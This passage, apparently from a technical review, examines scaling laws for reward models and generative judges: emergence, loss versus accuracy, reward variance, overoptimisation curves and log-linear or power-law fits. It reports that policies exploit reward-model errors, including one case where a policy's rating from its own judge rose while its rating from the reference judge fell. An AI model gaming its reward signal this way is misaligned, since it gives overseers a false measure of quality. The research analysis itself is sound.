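Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that fits both sides. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, varying only the random seed at each size. Near the size where the ability appeared, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that hadn't. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, but a study with one run per size would have recorded a jump if one model failed and the next larger one succeeded. They then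 reset the last layers of a 0.5-billion-parameter language model in 80 different ways and retrained it on a mixture with 10% multiple-choice questions. The runs again formed two clusters, even when measured by loss instead of accuracy.

Other recent results are mixed. According to the survey by Berti and colleagues, Gu and colleagues (2025) found sharp transitions in validation loss when models learned facts from a small part of their training data. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous abrupt changes in several continuous measures. But Sun and Wang (2025), also covered in the survey, found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks across thousands of public models. Averaging over so many models could hide jumps within a single family, so their result does not refute the other findings.

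The 2023 argument is therefore a valid warning about thresholds, but it doesn't explain every jump. Wang and colleagues claim to see emergence in the loss of reward models, so a threshold in the metric cannot fully explain that case. If a reward model's accuracy jumps, the researcher should plot the loss on the same pairs and train several seeds around the jump.

### More than two candidates

Some benchmarks ask the reward model to pick the best of several responses. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) offers one correct and three incorrect responses for most prompts, so chance accuracy is 25%. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower on it than on the original RewardBench, which uses pairs. Part of such a drop comes from the format. If the scores of correct and incorrect responses follow normal distributions with equal spread, a model that ranks 76% of pairs correctly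 picks the best of four 55% of the time, and one that ranks 92% of pairs correctly does so 82% of the time. The same improvement raises accuracy by 16 points on pairs and 27 points on sets of four, so slopes from the two formats are not comparable.

A common correction subtracts the chance level from accuracy and divides the result by one minus the chance level. Random guessing then scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1 in both formats, but the model with 76% accuracy on pairs still scores 0.52 on pairs and 0.40 in the other format.

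The overall score on RewardBench 2 is the unweighted average of six domain scores, with 102 to 495 prompts per domain. The domain for precise instructions has 160 prompts, so its standard error at 50% accuracy is 4 percentage points. Liu and colleagues' reward models built on Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 46.3% and 50.0% there, a difference of six prompts. The Ties domain, where a question has several correct answers, is scored on both accuracy and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread among the correct ones. A curve fitted to the overall score is therefore fitted to a mix of two metrics, with more noise than one would expect from 1,865 prompts.

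### Judges that return only a verdict

A generative judge is a language model that reads two responses and writes which one is better, sometimes after reasoning about them. It doesn't score either response, so you can't calculate the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends on the difference between two scores. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on verdicts from a 32-billion-parameter judge and measured their accuracy on 1,000 pairs of stories.

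If a judge answers immediately and the researcher can see the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B", the researcher can compute an equivalent loss from them. Miller recommends using such probabilities where possible, because they remove the randomness of sampling an answer. If the judge reasons first, its verdict depends on the reasoning it happens to write. The researcher can sample sixteen verdicts, for example, and use the fraction favouring each response as its probability, but if all sixteen favour the wrong response, the estimated loss is infinite. For such judges, and for any that return only text, accuracy is usually the practical choice.

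The judge may also favour whichever response comes first, so researchers often present each pair in both orders and must then decide how to count contradictory verdicts. Suppose a judge is consistent on 80% of pairs and right on 85% of those. Its accuracy is 68% if contradictions count as errors, 78% if they count as half right and 85% if the researcher drops them. If smaller judges contradict themselves more often, dropping those pairs inflates their accuracy more and flattens the scaling curve. Majority voting over several samples gave Raychev and colleagues modest gains, so the number of votes should also stay fixed across judge sizes.

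Malik and colleagues tested generative judges in two ways, by asking them to pick the best of four responses and by asking them to rate each response separately, and reported the better result for each model. This is reasonable for a leaderboard, but in a scaling study the higher-scoring method could change with model size and bend the curve.

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee that a judge will train a better policy. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, judges that reasoned first were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the 32-billion-parameter judge. Theory gives a reason to expect similar gaps for scoring models. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that a small error on pairs does not imply a small error in the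 scores, or vice versa.

### When accuracy is the better quantity to fit

Accuracy is the better choice when the researcher cannot refit a temperature, when the test labels come from a different source than the training labels, or when the study includes generative judges. It can also be stable when labels are noisy. Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets, and the reward model kept at least 88% of its highest accuracy in 14 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. Random flips at that rate change the best probabilities but not the majority preference on any pair, so the best ranking stays the same.

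Evidence from language models also suggests that accuracy can be worth fitting directly. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explained that multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast because it depends on the probabilities of particular wrong answers as well as the right one. But Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the largest compute in the fit. Their direct fit had an average relative error of 2.0%. Predicting the loss first and converting it to accuracy gave errors of 6.4% to 6.7%, even though this method often matched the fitted runs more closely.

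Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs less than five points above chance and assumed that a perfect model would reach 100%. With noisy preference labels, a perfect model would score lower, so the fit needs a lower ceiling, preferably estimated from repeated annotation. The models' accuracies should also span a range much wider than the paired standard error. If they all lie within two or three points of each other, or close to the ceiling, the loss after refitting a temperature is likely to be more informative than accuracy.

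## Measuring the policy that the reward model trains

A policy trained against a reward model writes new responses, and training pushes it towards those that the reward model scores too highly. Loss and accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can miss this effect, but a curve fitted to the quality of the policy's responses captures it. That curve also depends on the policy, the training method, the amount of optimisation and the judge used to measure quality.

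### Gold reward rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. With the starting policy's reward set to zero, they fitted

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

In both formulas, α represents the gain from optimisation and β the damage done as the policy exploits the reward model's errors. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). The caption to the paper's graph of predicted peak scores gives α/(2β), which is the peak's location, not its height. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where its height is βd.

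Researchers running a scaling study have to choose where on this curve to measure. Suppose α is 1 and a larger reward model lowers β from 0.20 to 0.15. Peak gold reward under best-of-N rises from 1.25 to 1.67, a gain of 33%. At a fixed KL divergence of 4, gold reward rises only from 1.2 to 1.4, or 17%. Reaching the first peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt and reaching the second takes about 180,000, so the predicted peak may be impractical to check for good reward models.

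The team chose both formulas by trial and error on all their curves. The best-of-N formula then passed the test on larger N described earlier. The evidence for the other formula is weaker because, although the team fitted it to the early part of each run and compared it with the rest, they had also used extrapolation to choose it. They rejected a version with log(1 + d), which has a finite slope at d = 0, because it extrapolated much worse. The version they kept has an infinite slope there, so it probably fails for very small amounts of optimisation. They found no satisfactory formula for the score that the reward model itself gives to the optimised policy.

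KL divergence is also a poor scale for comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-N, because reinforcement learning used far more of it both to reach peak gold reward and to go past it. The starting policy matters too. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less gold reward than one with 1.2 billion, although both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

### How the coefficients change with size and data

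Gao and colleagues turned these curves into a scaling law for reward models by fitting them separately for each model size and looking for a trend in the coefficients. For best-of-N, both α and β changed roughly logarithmically with model size. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for all sizes, while β fell as the reward model grew, which means that larger models withstood more optimisation.

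A logarithmic trend in β cannot continue forever. If β falls by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in reward-model size, it reaches zero at some finite size, where the formulas predict that gold reward never peaks. The tests on stronger optimisation do not address this problem, because they did not involve predicting the coefficients of larger reward models from those of smaller ones. The team also left out two models below 3 million parameters that performed close to chance and did not fit the trend.

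The amount of preference data had a less regular effect. More data gave higher gold reward and less overoptimisation, but the coefficients followed no clean trend, and the paper gives no formula for them. Aouad and colleagues later proposed a formula in which gold reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of preference pairs.

Policy results also help check the finding that reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 pairs. The validation loss was 0.686 with 2,000 pairs and 0.655 with 8,000, against 0.693 for chance. Below the 2,000-pair threshold, the gold reward after best-of-N sampling also stayed near its starting level, which shows that the rankings were poor. The loss alone could not show this, because it can be near chance when the order is good but the scores are too close together. The threshold was much the same at every model size. The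 paper notes that this contradicts other internal results and may be specific to the setup, so 2,000 pairs should not serve as a general minimum.

### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

Raychev and colleagues did a similar study with generative judges, all built on Qwen3 models. They trained a 32-billion-parameter reference judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, using votes to determine which story counted as better. This judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs, and the team used it to label new pairs for training the smaller judges. At each of five sizes, they trained one judge to give a verdict immediately, by imitating the correct answer, and another to reason first, through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

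The team then used the judges to train policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. At each step, the policy generated two stories per prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and training made the preferred story more likely relative to the other. Every ten steps, the team saved the policy's stories and used the reference judge to compare them with those of other policies. They converted the results to Elo ratings, which use the Bradley-Terry formula, scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

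The reasoning judges were more accurate, but the verdict-only judges usually trained policies with a higher peak rating. The table shows the verdict-only policies' lead in each of the eight matched settings.

| Policy parameters | Judge parameters | Lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
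| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Five of the intervals lie entirely above zero. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the recorded comparisons, not the variation between training runs. The eight settings are also not independent tests, because four of them use the same two 4-billion-parameter judges. If one of those judges happened to train badly, it would affect all four rows.

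A separate experiment compared policies trained with successive checkpoints of one reasoning judge. The checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. The response format and training method were the same for both, so this is cleaner evidence that a more accurate judge can produce a worse policy, although it comes from a single run.

Between steps 320 and 460, a policy exploited the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge it was trained with. Its rating from that judge rose from 1808 to 1972, while its rating from the reference judge fell from 803 to 501. At step 460, the reference judge gave a slightly higher rating, 542, to a policy trained with an untrained judge of the same size and format. A researcher who measured only the last step would have concluded that training the judge did harm, although the trained judge's policy had the higher peak rating.

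The paper also fits a scaling formula, which it calls descriptive. For each type of judge, the rating is a constant plus one slope times the logarithm of policy size and another times the logarithm of judge size. When each run is scored by the average of its five best ratings, doubling the judge's size adds 136 points for verdict-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. A 136-point gain multiplies the odds of winning a comparison by about 2.2. The formula explains 95% of the variance among the 16 runs.

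That figure is weak evidence for the formula, which has six coefficients for 16 points, or three for the eight points of each judge type. The runs varied either the policy size or the judge size from a common setting of 4 billion parameters, never both, so they cannot test whether the two effects add up as the formula assumes. A forecast for an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 14-billion-parameter judge would rest on that assumption. The trend is also not smooth, since the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge trained a slightly better policy than the 14-billion-parameter one.

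The main comparison has two further weaknesses. The judges differed in training method as well as in whether they reasoned, so the result does not show that reasoning makes a judge worse for training policies. The reference judge was itself a verdict-only Qwen3 model and may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. When the team asked a different Qwen3 model to compare stories from two of the settings, it preferred the verdict-only judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to even. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only judge's best policy opened with the same line, which human readers would probably mark down.

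### Similar preference scores, different policies

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators* found a related gap in reward models that return scores. Its models are pre-trained, without human labels, to recognise whether two responses came from the same policy, and then trained on 150,000 examples ranked by people. They score each response by comparing it with a reference answer. The paper reports similar preference accuracy for its two model sizes, 74.0% with 1.8 billion parameters and 76.3% with 7 billion, but a clear advantage for the larger model in reinforcement learning.

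That advantage varied widely between policies. Across four policies, the larger reward model raised the average score on 20 benchmarks by 0.6, 3.6, 0.6 and 1.9 points more than the smaller one. The larger model was also pre-trained on about four times as much data, so size alone may not explain the difference. An experiment that removed the pre-training gives better evidence. The table shows its results for a policy that started with a benchmark average of 56.5.

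| Reward model | Preference accuracy | Policy's benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion, pre-trained | 74.0% | 62.6 |
| 1.8 billion, not pre-trained | 72.6% | 59.5 |
| 7 billion, pre-trained | 76.3% | 63.2 |
| 7 billion, not pre-trained | 76.5% | 60.8 |

At 7 billion parameters, pre-training left preference accuracy almost unchanged but added 2.4 points to the policy's average. The small pre-trained model trained a better policy than the large one without pre-training, despite being 2.5 points less accurate. If a team changed its pre-training between sizes, a curve fitted to accuracy could miss most of the effect on the policy.

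*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also found that larger reward models trained better policies, across sizes from 7 to 72 billion parameters, but a higher RewardBench score did not always mean a better policy. The 7-billion-parameter model rewarded longer and longer answers, while the 72-billion-parameter model kept answer length much more stable. The largest model gave about 3% higher accuracy than the smallest on a mathematics test, but the choice of reward model made less than 1% difference on coding tests.

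### Why accuracy does not determine training value

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) attributes part of this gap to the spread of the scores. Reinforcement learning makes responses more likely if they score above the policy's average and less likely if they score below it. When a reward model gives almost the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the policy has little to learn from, even if the scores rank those responses correctly.

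The relevant quantity is the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores across the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn at random. The paper proves that the minimum time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least inversely proportional to the cube root of this variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this lower bound ten times longer. For a simplified policy, it also proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the policy arbitrarily slowly, while a very inaccurate one improves it quickly.

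Refitting a temperature on held-out pairs does not solve this. A reward model may separate the responses in a benchmark well but barely separate the ones a particular policy generates. The same reward model can therefore train one policy well and another poorly, as Razin and colleagues also prove.

In their main experiment, they trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset. A larger reference model labelled all the response pairs. They made a sixth reward model by squeezing the reference model's scores closer together without changing their order. The table compares the six models, with all scores on a common scale.

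| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed reference scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass of policy training, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation doesn't establish a general rule, because there were only a handful of reward models and one was designed to be accurate but improve the policy slowly. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

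The first five rows also show how much the choice of test responses matters. The reward model trained only on the dataset does best on the dataset's responses and worst on the policy's. Reward models with this pattern were poor at training policies, and the policies tended to exploit them.

High variance alone is not enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own scores, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the highest gold reward. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because optimizing against an inaccurate model eventually makes the policy worse. Slow learning is not a problem for best-of-N sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

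This theory covers reward models that return scores. For judges that return verdicts, Raychev and colleagues point out that two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions if they err on different pairs. They did not measure whether this happened. For scores, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) similarly points out that accuracy counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful, although some are harmless or even help the policy. Weighting errors by their harm usually made accuracy a better predictor of policy performance, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

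### Reasons to fit a static metric anyway

Policy training takes a lot of compute. In the experiments with pre-trained reward models, most policy-training runs used 32 GPUs for about 48 hours, or roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter reward model on human rankings took about eight GPU-hours. A scaling study with ten reward models, two policies and three random seeds would need 60 policy-training runs, whereas measuring accuracy only requires each reward model to score a fixed set of responses.

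Static metrics are also easier to reproduce, because another team can score the same pairs and should get nearly the same answer. To reproduce a policy result, the team needs the same starting policy, training settings and reference judge. A single setting can outweigh the effect under study. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, the peak rating among snapshots with a recorded KL divergence rose from 357 to 1122. By their formula, a verdict-only judge would have to double in size more than five times to raise the rating as much. The ratings come from separate tournaments, however, so they are only roughly comparable.

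The low correlations between accuracy and policy quality can be misleading too. *R-Align* (2026) found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 for generative judges on three benchmarks. On one of them, all the judges scored between 73% and 76%, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. If accuracy and policy quality had a correlation of 0.9 across a wide range of models, the correlation would fall to about 0.38 among models whose accuracy varied only a fifth as much. A scaling study usually covers a wider range, so accuracy may work better there than for choosing among leading models. But a score that also took the judges' reasoning into account had a correlation of 0.95 on the same benchmark, so the narrow range doesn't fully explain the low correlation.

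How well a static metric works also depends on how the reward model will be used. Malik and colleagues found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 tracked best-of-N performance closely but predicted reinforcement learning results less completely. Policies trained this way could do much worse when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy, even if it scored well on the benchmark. A team that plans to use best-of-N can therefore rely more heavily on an accuracy curve.

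For reinforcement learning, a sensible compromise is to fit the curve to a static metric and train policies with only a few of the reward models, including the smallest and the largest. The held-out pairs should include responses from the policy that the team intends to train, and the team should report the reward variance on those responses. Best-of-N sampling is an intermediate check that takes less compute than training policies, because the team can generate one set of responses and use every reward model to select from it. If the reward models rank differently across these tests, the team should not use the static curve to choose one for training the policy.

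## Log-linear fits of accuracy

The log-linear form models accuracy as a straight-line function of the logarithm of scale. It is easy to fit and useful for small extrapolations in scale, but it does not indicate where accuracy stops improving.

### An equation for helpfulness data

Bai and colleagues trained seven reward models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. When they trained the models only on helpfulness comparisons, accuracy roughly followed

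accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10^11) + 0.015 log(D/80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of preference pairs. The constant 0.72 is the predicted accuracy at 100 billion parameters and 80,000 pairs, which is about twice the size of the largest model they trained.

The paper does not state the base of the logarithm next to the equation. Elsewhere it gives (log 10)/400 as about 1/174, which is true only for natural logarithms, so the equation almost certainly uses them too. Doubling the data then adds 0.015 × log 2, or 1.0 percentage point, and doubling the parameters adds 0.5 points. With base-10 logarithms, the gains would be only 0.45 and 0.2 points. Under either base, doubling the data adds about 2.1 times as much accuracy as doubling the parameters, so a model would have to be 4.4 times larger to match the gain from doubling the data.

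For the data term, the team measured accuracy at successive points in each training run instead of training a separate model on each amount of data. This works because they trained for a single pass at a fixed learning rate, so a model halfway through its run resembles one trained on half the data. The method yields many points with little compute, but points from one run are weaker evidence than the same number of separate runs because they share the same starting weights and order of examples.

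At 80,000 pairs, the equation gives 65.7% for the smallest model and 71.5% for the largest, so a 4,000-fold increase in size adds less than six percentage points. The team found less consistent trends when it trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data together, and it published no equation for the mixture.

### Why a straight line fits nearby and fails far away

If the accuracy ceiling on this dataset is 80%, the equation's prediction for a model with 100 billion parameters passes it at about 17 million pairs. The prediction reaches 100% near 10^13 pairs. The predicted crossing point depends heavily on the ceiling, because each extra point of accuracy requires nearly twice as much data. If the ceiling is 75%, the top of the range implied by the 63% agreement rate, the prediction passes it at only 590,000 pairs. The true ceiling may well be higher than 75%, since Bai and colleagues suspected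 that the sample behind the agreement rate was unrepresentative. Their reward models were several points less accurate on that sample than on the full test set.

The line can fit well and still fail later because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. Let accuracy be a smooth function f of u = log P and v = log D. Near a reference point (u₀, v₀), the first-order Taylor expansion is

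f(u, v) ≈ f(u₀, v₀) + a(u − u₀) + b(v − v₀),

where a and b are the slopes of f at that point. Because u − u₀ equals log(P/P₀) and v − v₀ equals log(D/D₀), this is the same form as the published equation. If only the amount of data changes, the leading error is ½c(v − v₀)², where c is the curvature of f in that direction. Going twice as many doublings away from the reference point makes this error about four times as large.

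The table compares the straight line with three curves that level off at different ceilings. Each curve has the form C − (C − 0.72)(D/80,000)^(−α), where C is the ceiling and α = 0.015/(C − 0.72), so it matches the line's accuracy and slope at 80,000 pairs.

| Preference pairs | Straight line | Ceiling 75% | Ceiling 80% | Ceiling 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 69.9% | 69.0% | 69.6% | 69.8% |
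| 80,000 | 72.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| 160,000 | 73.0% | 72.9% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| 800,000 | 75.5% | 74.1% | 74.8% | 75.2% |
| 8 million | 78.9% | 74.7% | 76.6% | 78.1% |
| 80 million | 82.4% | 74.9% | 77.8% | 80.7% |

Between 20,000 and 160,000 pairs, the curve with an 80% ceiling stays within 0.3 points of the line. Bai and colleagues held out 5% of their pairs, or about 4,800 for helpfulness, so the standard error of a single accuracy measurement was about 0.65 points. Data from this range could hardly distinguish the curve from the line, although the two differ by 4.6 points at 80 million pairs.

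### Model size and data are not independent

The equation has separate terms for model size and data, so it predicts the same gain from doubling the data whether the model has 13 million parameters or 52 billion. A second-order expansion would include a product term, k(u − u₀)(v − v₀), which lets the value of data depend on model size. Leaving it out means assuming that k is zero.

A possible ceiling on accuracy is a reason to doubt this. Suppose that each doubling of data or parameters removes a fixed percentage of the remaining distance to an 80% ceiling, with the percentages chosen to match the equation's slopes at its reference point. Doubling the data from 80,000 pairs then adds 1.0 point for a model with 100 billion parameters but 1.8 points for one with 100 million, because the smaller model is further from the ceiling.

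Shen and colleagues found that, on all four of their preference datasets, their two 7-billion-parameter models gained less accuracy from each doubling of data than their models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters. The models came from different families, so size may not be the only cause. One of the larger models had also been trained on part of one dataset beforehand, but the pattern held on datasets released after that model.

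A researcher can test for an interaction by fitting the equation with and without the product term and checking which version better predicts runs left out of the fit. This requires runs with several different amounts of data at each model size.

### Summarisation broke the pattern

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had measured similar gains on a different task in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. People compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and the team trained seven reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 of these comparisons. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

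Doubling the data raises accuracy about as much for summaries as for helpfulness, but doubling the model size raises it almost four times as much for summaries. The two studies therefore suggest prioritizing model size for summaries and data for helpfulness. Doubling the model size adds more accuracy than doubling the data for summaries, but about half as much for helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues found no simple trend to fit when they trained their own models on the summarisation dataset. The learning curves changed sharply somewhere between 200 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that this might be because a 6-billion-parameter model had generated the data. Given the spacing of their models, only about two sizes lay inside that interval, too few to tell a sudden jump from a short, steep rise.

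This break also makes the 1.8-point figure harder to interpret. Stiennon and colleagues trained models over almost the same range, so their average may combine a stretch of slow improvement with one of rapid improvement. If so, a team with a 13-billion-parameter model would have no reason to expect a 1.8-point gain from the next doubling. But the two teams prepared their models differently before training them on human preferences, so the break may occur at a different size in the earlier study, or not at all.

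### Later measurements

Later studies report a wide range of slopes. On a safety dataset, Shen and colleagues measured average gains of 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling of data, depending on the model. They also cite the developers of Meta's Llama 2 language model, who found that reward-model accuracy was still improving at 2.9 million examples.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports results for a 125-million-parameter model trained on the dialogue data from Bai and colleagues. Average accuracy was 60.4% with a tenth of the training data, 63.1% with a fifth and 65.6% with two fifths. The paper describes these as diminishing returns, and each additional pair did help less than the one before. But the two doublings added 2.7 and 2.5 points, which is almost exactly a log-linear trend. Extending that trend to half the data predicts about 66.4%,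 but accuracy fell to 64.9%. This could be the start of a plateau or an unlucky run.

A plateau is clearer in *CDRRM* (2026), which trained a generative judge to compare responses using a written list of criteria for each prompt. Performance improved markedly as the training set grew from 1,000 to 3,000 examples, then stayed level up to 20,000. The paper's explanation is that explicit criteria make the task easy to learn from few examples. A log-linear fit to the results up to 3,000 examples would have predicted further gains over almost three more doublings of the training set.

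Liu and colleagues trained all their reward models on the same 26 million pairs, which makes them useful for studying the effect of model size. The scores below are averages over seven benchmarks with different formats, so gains in these scores are not directly comparable with gains in accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Base model | Increase in parameters | Change in average score | Gain per doubling |
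|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 1.7 billion | 70.9 to 75.2 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 | 1.7 to 4 billion | 75.2 to 77.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 | 4 to 8 billion | 77.8 to 79.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama | 1 to 3 billion | 72.3 to 77.1 | 3.0 |
| Llama | 3 to 8 billion | 77.1 to 85.8 | 6.1 |

The gain per doubling of model size falls by half across the Qwen3 models and doubles across the Llama models. A line through the two smallest Qwen3 models would overestimate the score of the largest by 2.3 points, while a line fitted the same way to the Llama models would underestimate the largest by 4.4 points. The largest Llama model comes from a different release than the two smaller ones, so its advantage may reflect better pre-training as well as size. The Qwen3 results are harder to explain this way, and they show clear curvature over only a 13-fold range of sizes.

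The square-root formula that Aouad and colleagues proposed for gold reward also bends on a logarithmic axis.

### Equal numbers of pairs can contain different amounts of information

The variable D counts pairs regardless of their content. In an experiment on an early, 16-million-pair version of their dataset, Liu and colleagues found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, while adding filtered and corrected pairs kept raising the score. The slope for the same public data sources was therefore close to zero without curation and clearly positive with it.

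Prompt variety also matters. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 mathematics questions. They varied the amount of data by changing either the number of solutions per question or the number of questions, keeping 40 solutions for each. For example, 55,000 solutions can come from all 11,000 questions with five solutions each or from an eighth of the questions with 40 each. At equal dataset sizes, using more questions consistently improved best-of-N sampling results.

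How a team chooses the two responses in a pair can affect accuracy as much as two doublings of the number of pairs. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) generated N responses to each prompt and paired the one that a reference reward model scored highest with either a random response or the worst one. With N = 16, 2,048 pairs gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The larger dataset took half as much compute to generate, because it needed 16,384 responses instead of 32,768, but the smaller one may be the better choice if human labelling is the main cost.

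A fitted data slope estimates the gain from adding more pairs of the same kind. If a team improves its curation, broadens its prompts or changes its sampling as the dataset grows, the slope includes the effect of those changes. The next doubling of the dataset will then match the prediction only if the team keeps making similar improvements.

### Choosing the next doubling

The log-linear form is most useful for deciding whether to double the data or the model next, because the unknown ceiling hardly affects predicted accuracy after one doubling. In the table of hypothetical curves, accuracy at 160,000 pairs is between 72.9% and 73.0% whether the ceiling is 75%, 80% or 100%.

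The decision also depends on cost. Under the helpfulness equation, doubling the data gives more accuracy per dollar if it costs less than 2.1 times as much as doubling the model. With the gains that Stiennon and colleagues measured, that threshold falls to 0.6 times. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that each human-labelled pair costs $1.30. At that price, going from 80,000 to 160,000 pairs costs $104,000 and adds about one point of accuracy. The next point requires another 160,000 pairs and costs $208,000, even if the slope stays constant. Doubling the model also raises the cost of every later use, including scoring responses during policy training.

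The slopes should come from the largest runs available, because the slope may be different at smaller sizes. For the Qwen3 models, the average gain over the whole range is 2.2 points per doubling, but the last doubling added only 1.5. A slope from the last interval alone is less reliable, since test-set noise and differences between training runs affect a single step more than a long trend. Using three or four sizes near the top of the range is a reasonable compromise if the slopes between them agree.

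Even then, the comparison is only reliable when the two slopes differ by more than the scatter around the line. Raychev and colleagues' log-linear fit of policy ratings can be used to check this, because they tried doubling the policy and doubling the judge, starting each time from a 4-billion-parameter policy and a judge of equal size. For judges that answer immediately, the fit predicts a 40-point rating advantage for doubling the policy, and the observed advantage was 132 points. For judges that reason first, the fit predicts an advantage of only 3 points for doubling the policy, but doubling the judge worked better by 86 points. The typical error of the fit was 51 points, so a predicted difference of 3 points was too small to show which option was better, even though the fit included both runs.

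## Power laws with and without a constant

Unlike the log-linear form, power laws and saturating curves level off, but at different values. The models used for a fit often give little information about which value is right.

### Where each curve ends up

In the table, x is the number of parameters, the number of preference pairs or the amount of compute, and K is the accuracy ceiling.

| Curve | Formula | Limit as x grows | Limit as x shrinks to zero |
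|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear loss | a − b log x | falls below zero | rises without limit |
| Pure power law | A x^(−α) | 0 | rises without limit |
| Power law plus constant | E + A x^(−α) | E | rises without limit |
| Saturating loss | E + (log 2 − E) · h/(1 + h), with h = a x^(−α) | E | log 2, the chance loss |
| Saturating accuracy | 1/2 + (K − 1/2) · exp(−A x^(−α)) | K | 1/2 |

Because noisy human labels keep the loss above its floor, a pure power law can describe such data only over a limited range.

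The constant E also includes the loss caused by whatever the researcher held fixed. If a study varies model size but always trains on 80,000 pairs, E is higher than the loss floor, because more data would still lower the loss.

The saturating loss curve comes from *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026), which sets the curve's upper limit to the chance loss instead of estimating it from the runs. The fraction h/(1 + h) equals σ(log a − α log x), so the curve is a sigmoid in the logarithm of scale. When h is small, the curve is almost identical to a power law plus a constant.

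The two curves differ most for weak models. For example, a pure power law through the losses Gao and colleagues measured with 2,000 and 8,000 pairs predicts a loss worse than chance below about 1,500 pairs. A saturating curve can include runs that small without predicting a loss worse than chance.

For accuracy, Krajewski and colleagues fitted a pure power law to −log(accuracy), after rescaling multiple-choice scores so that guessing counted as zero. Adding a ceiling for noisy labels gives the last row of the table. On a logarithmic axis, this curve is S-shaped and is steepest when accuracy has covered 1/e, or about 37%, of the distance from chance to the ceiling. If chance is 50% and the ceiling is 80%, the steepest point is at 61% accuracy. The helpfulness models of Bai and colleagues scored roughly 66% to 72%, so on such a curve they would already be past that point, and each further doubling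 would add less.

Some proposed curves never level off. For example, Aouad and colleagues' square-root formula for gold reward grows without limit, though more and more slowly.

### Varying parameters and data together

The usual formula for parameters N and preference pairs D adds two power laws to a constant:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

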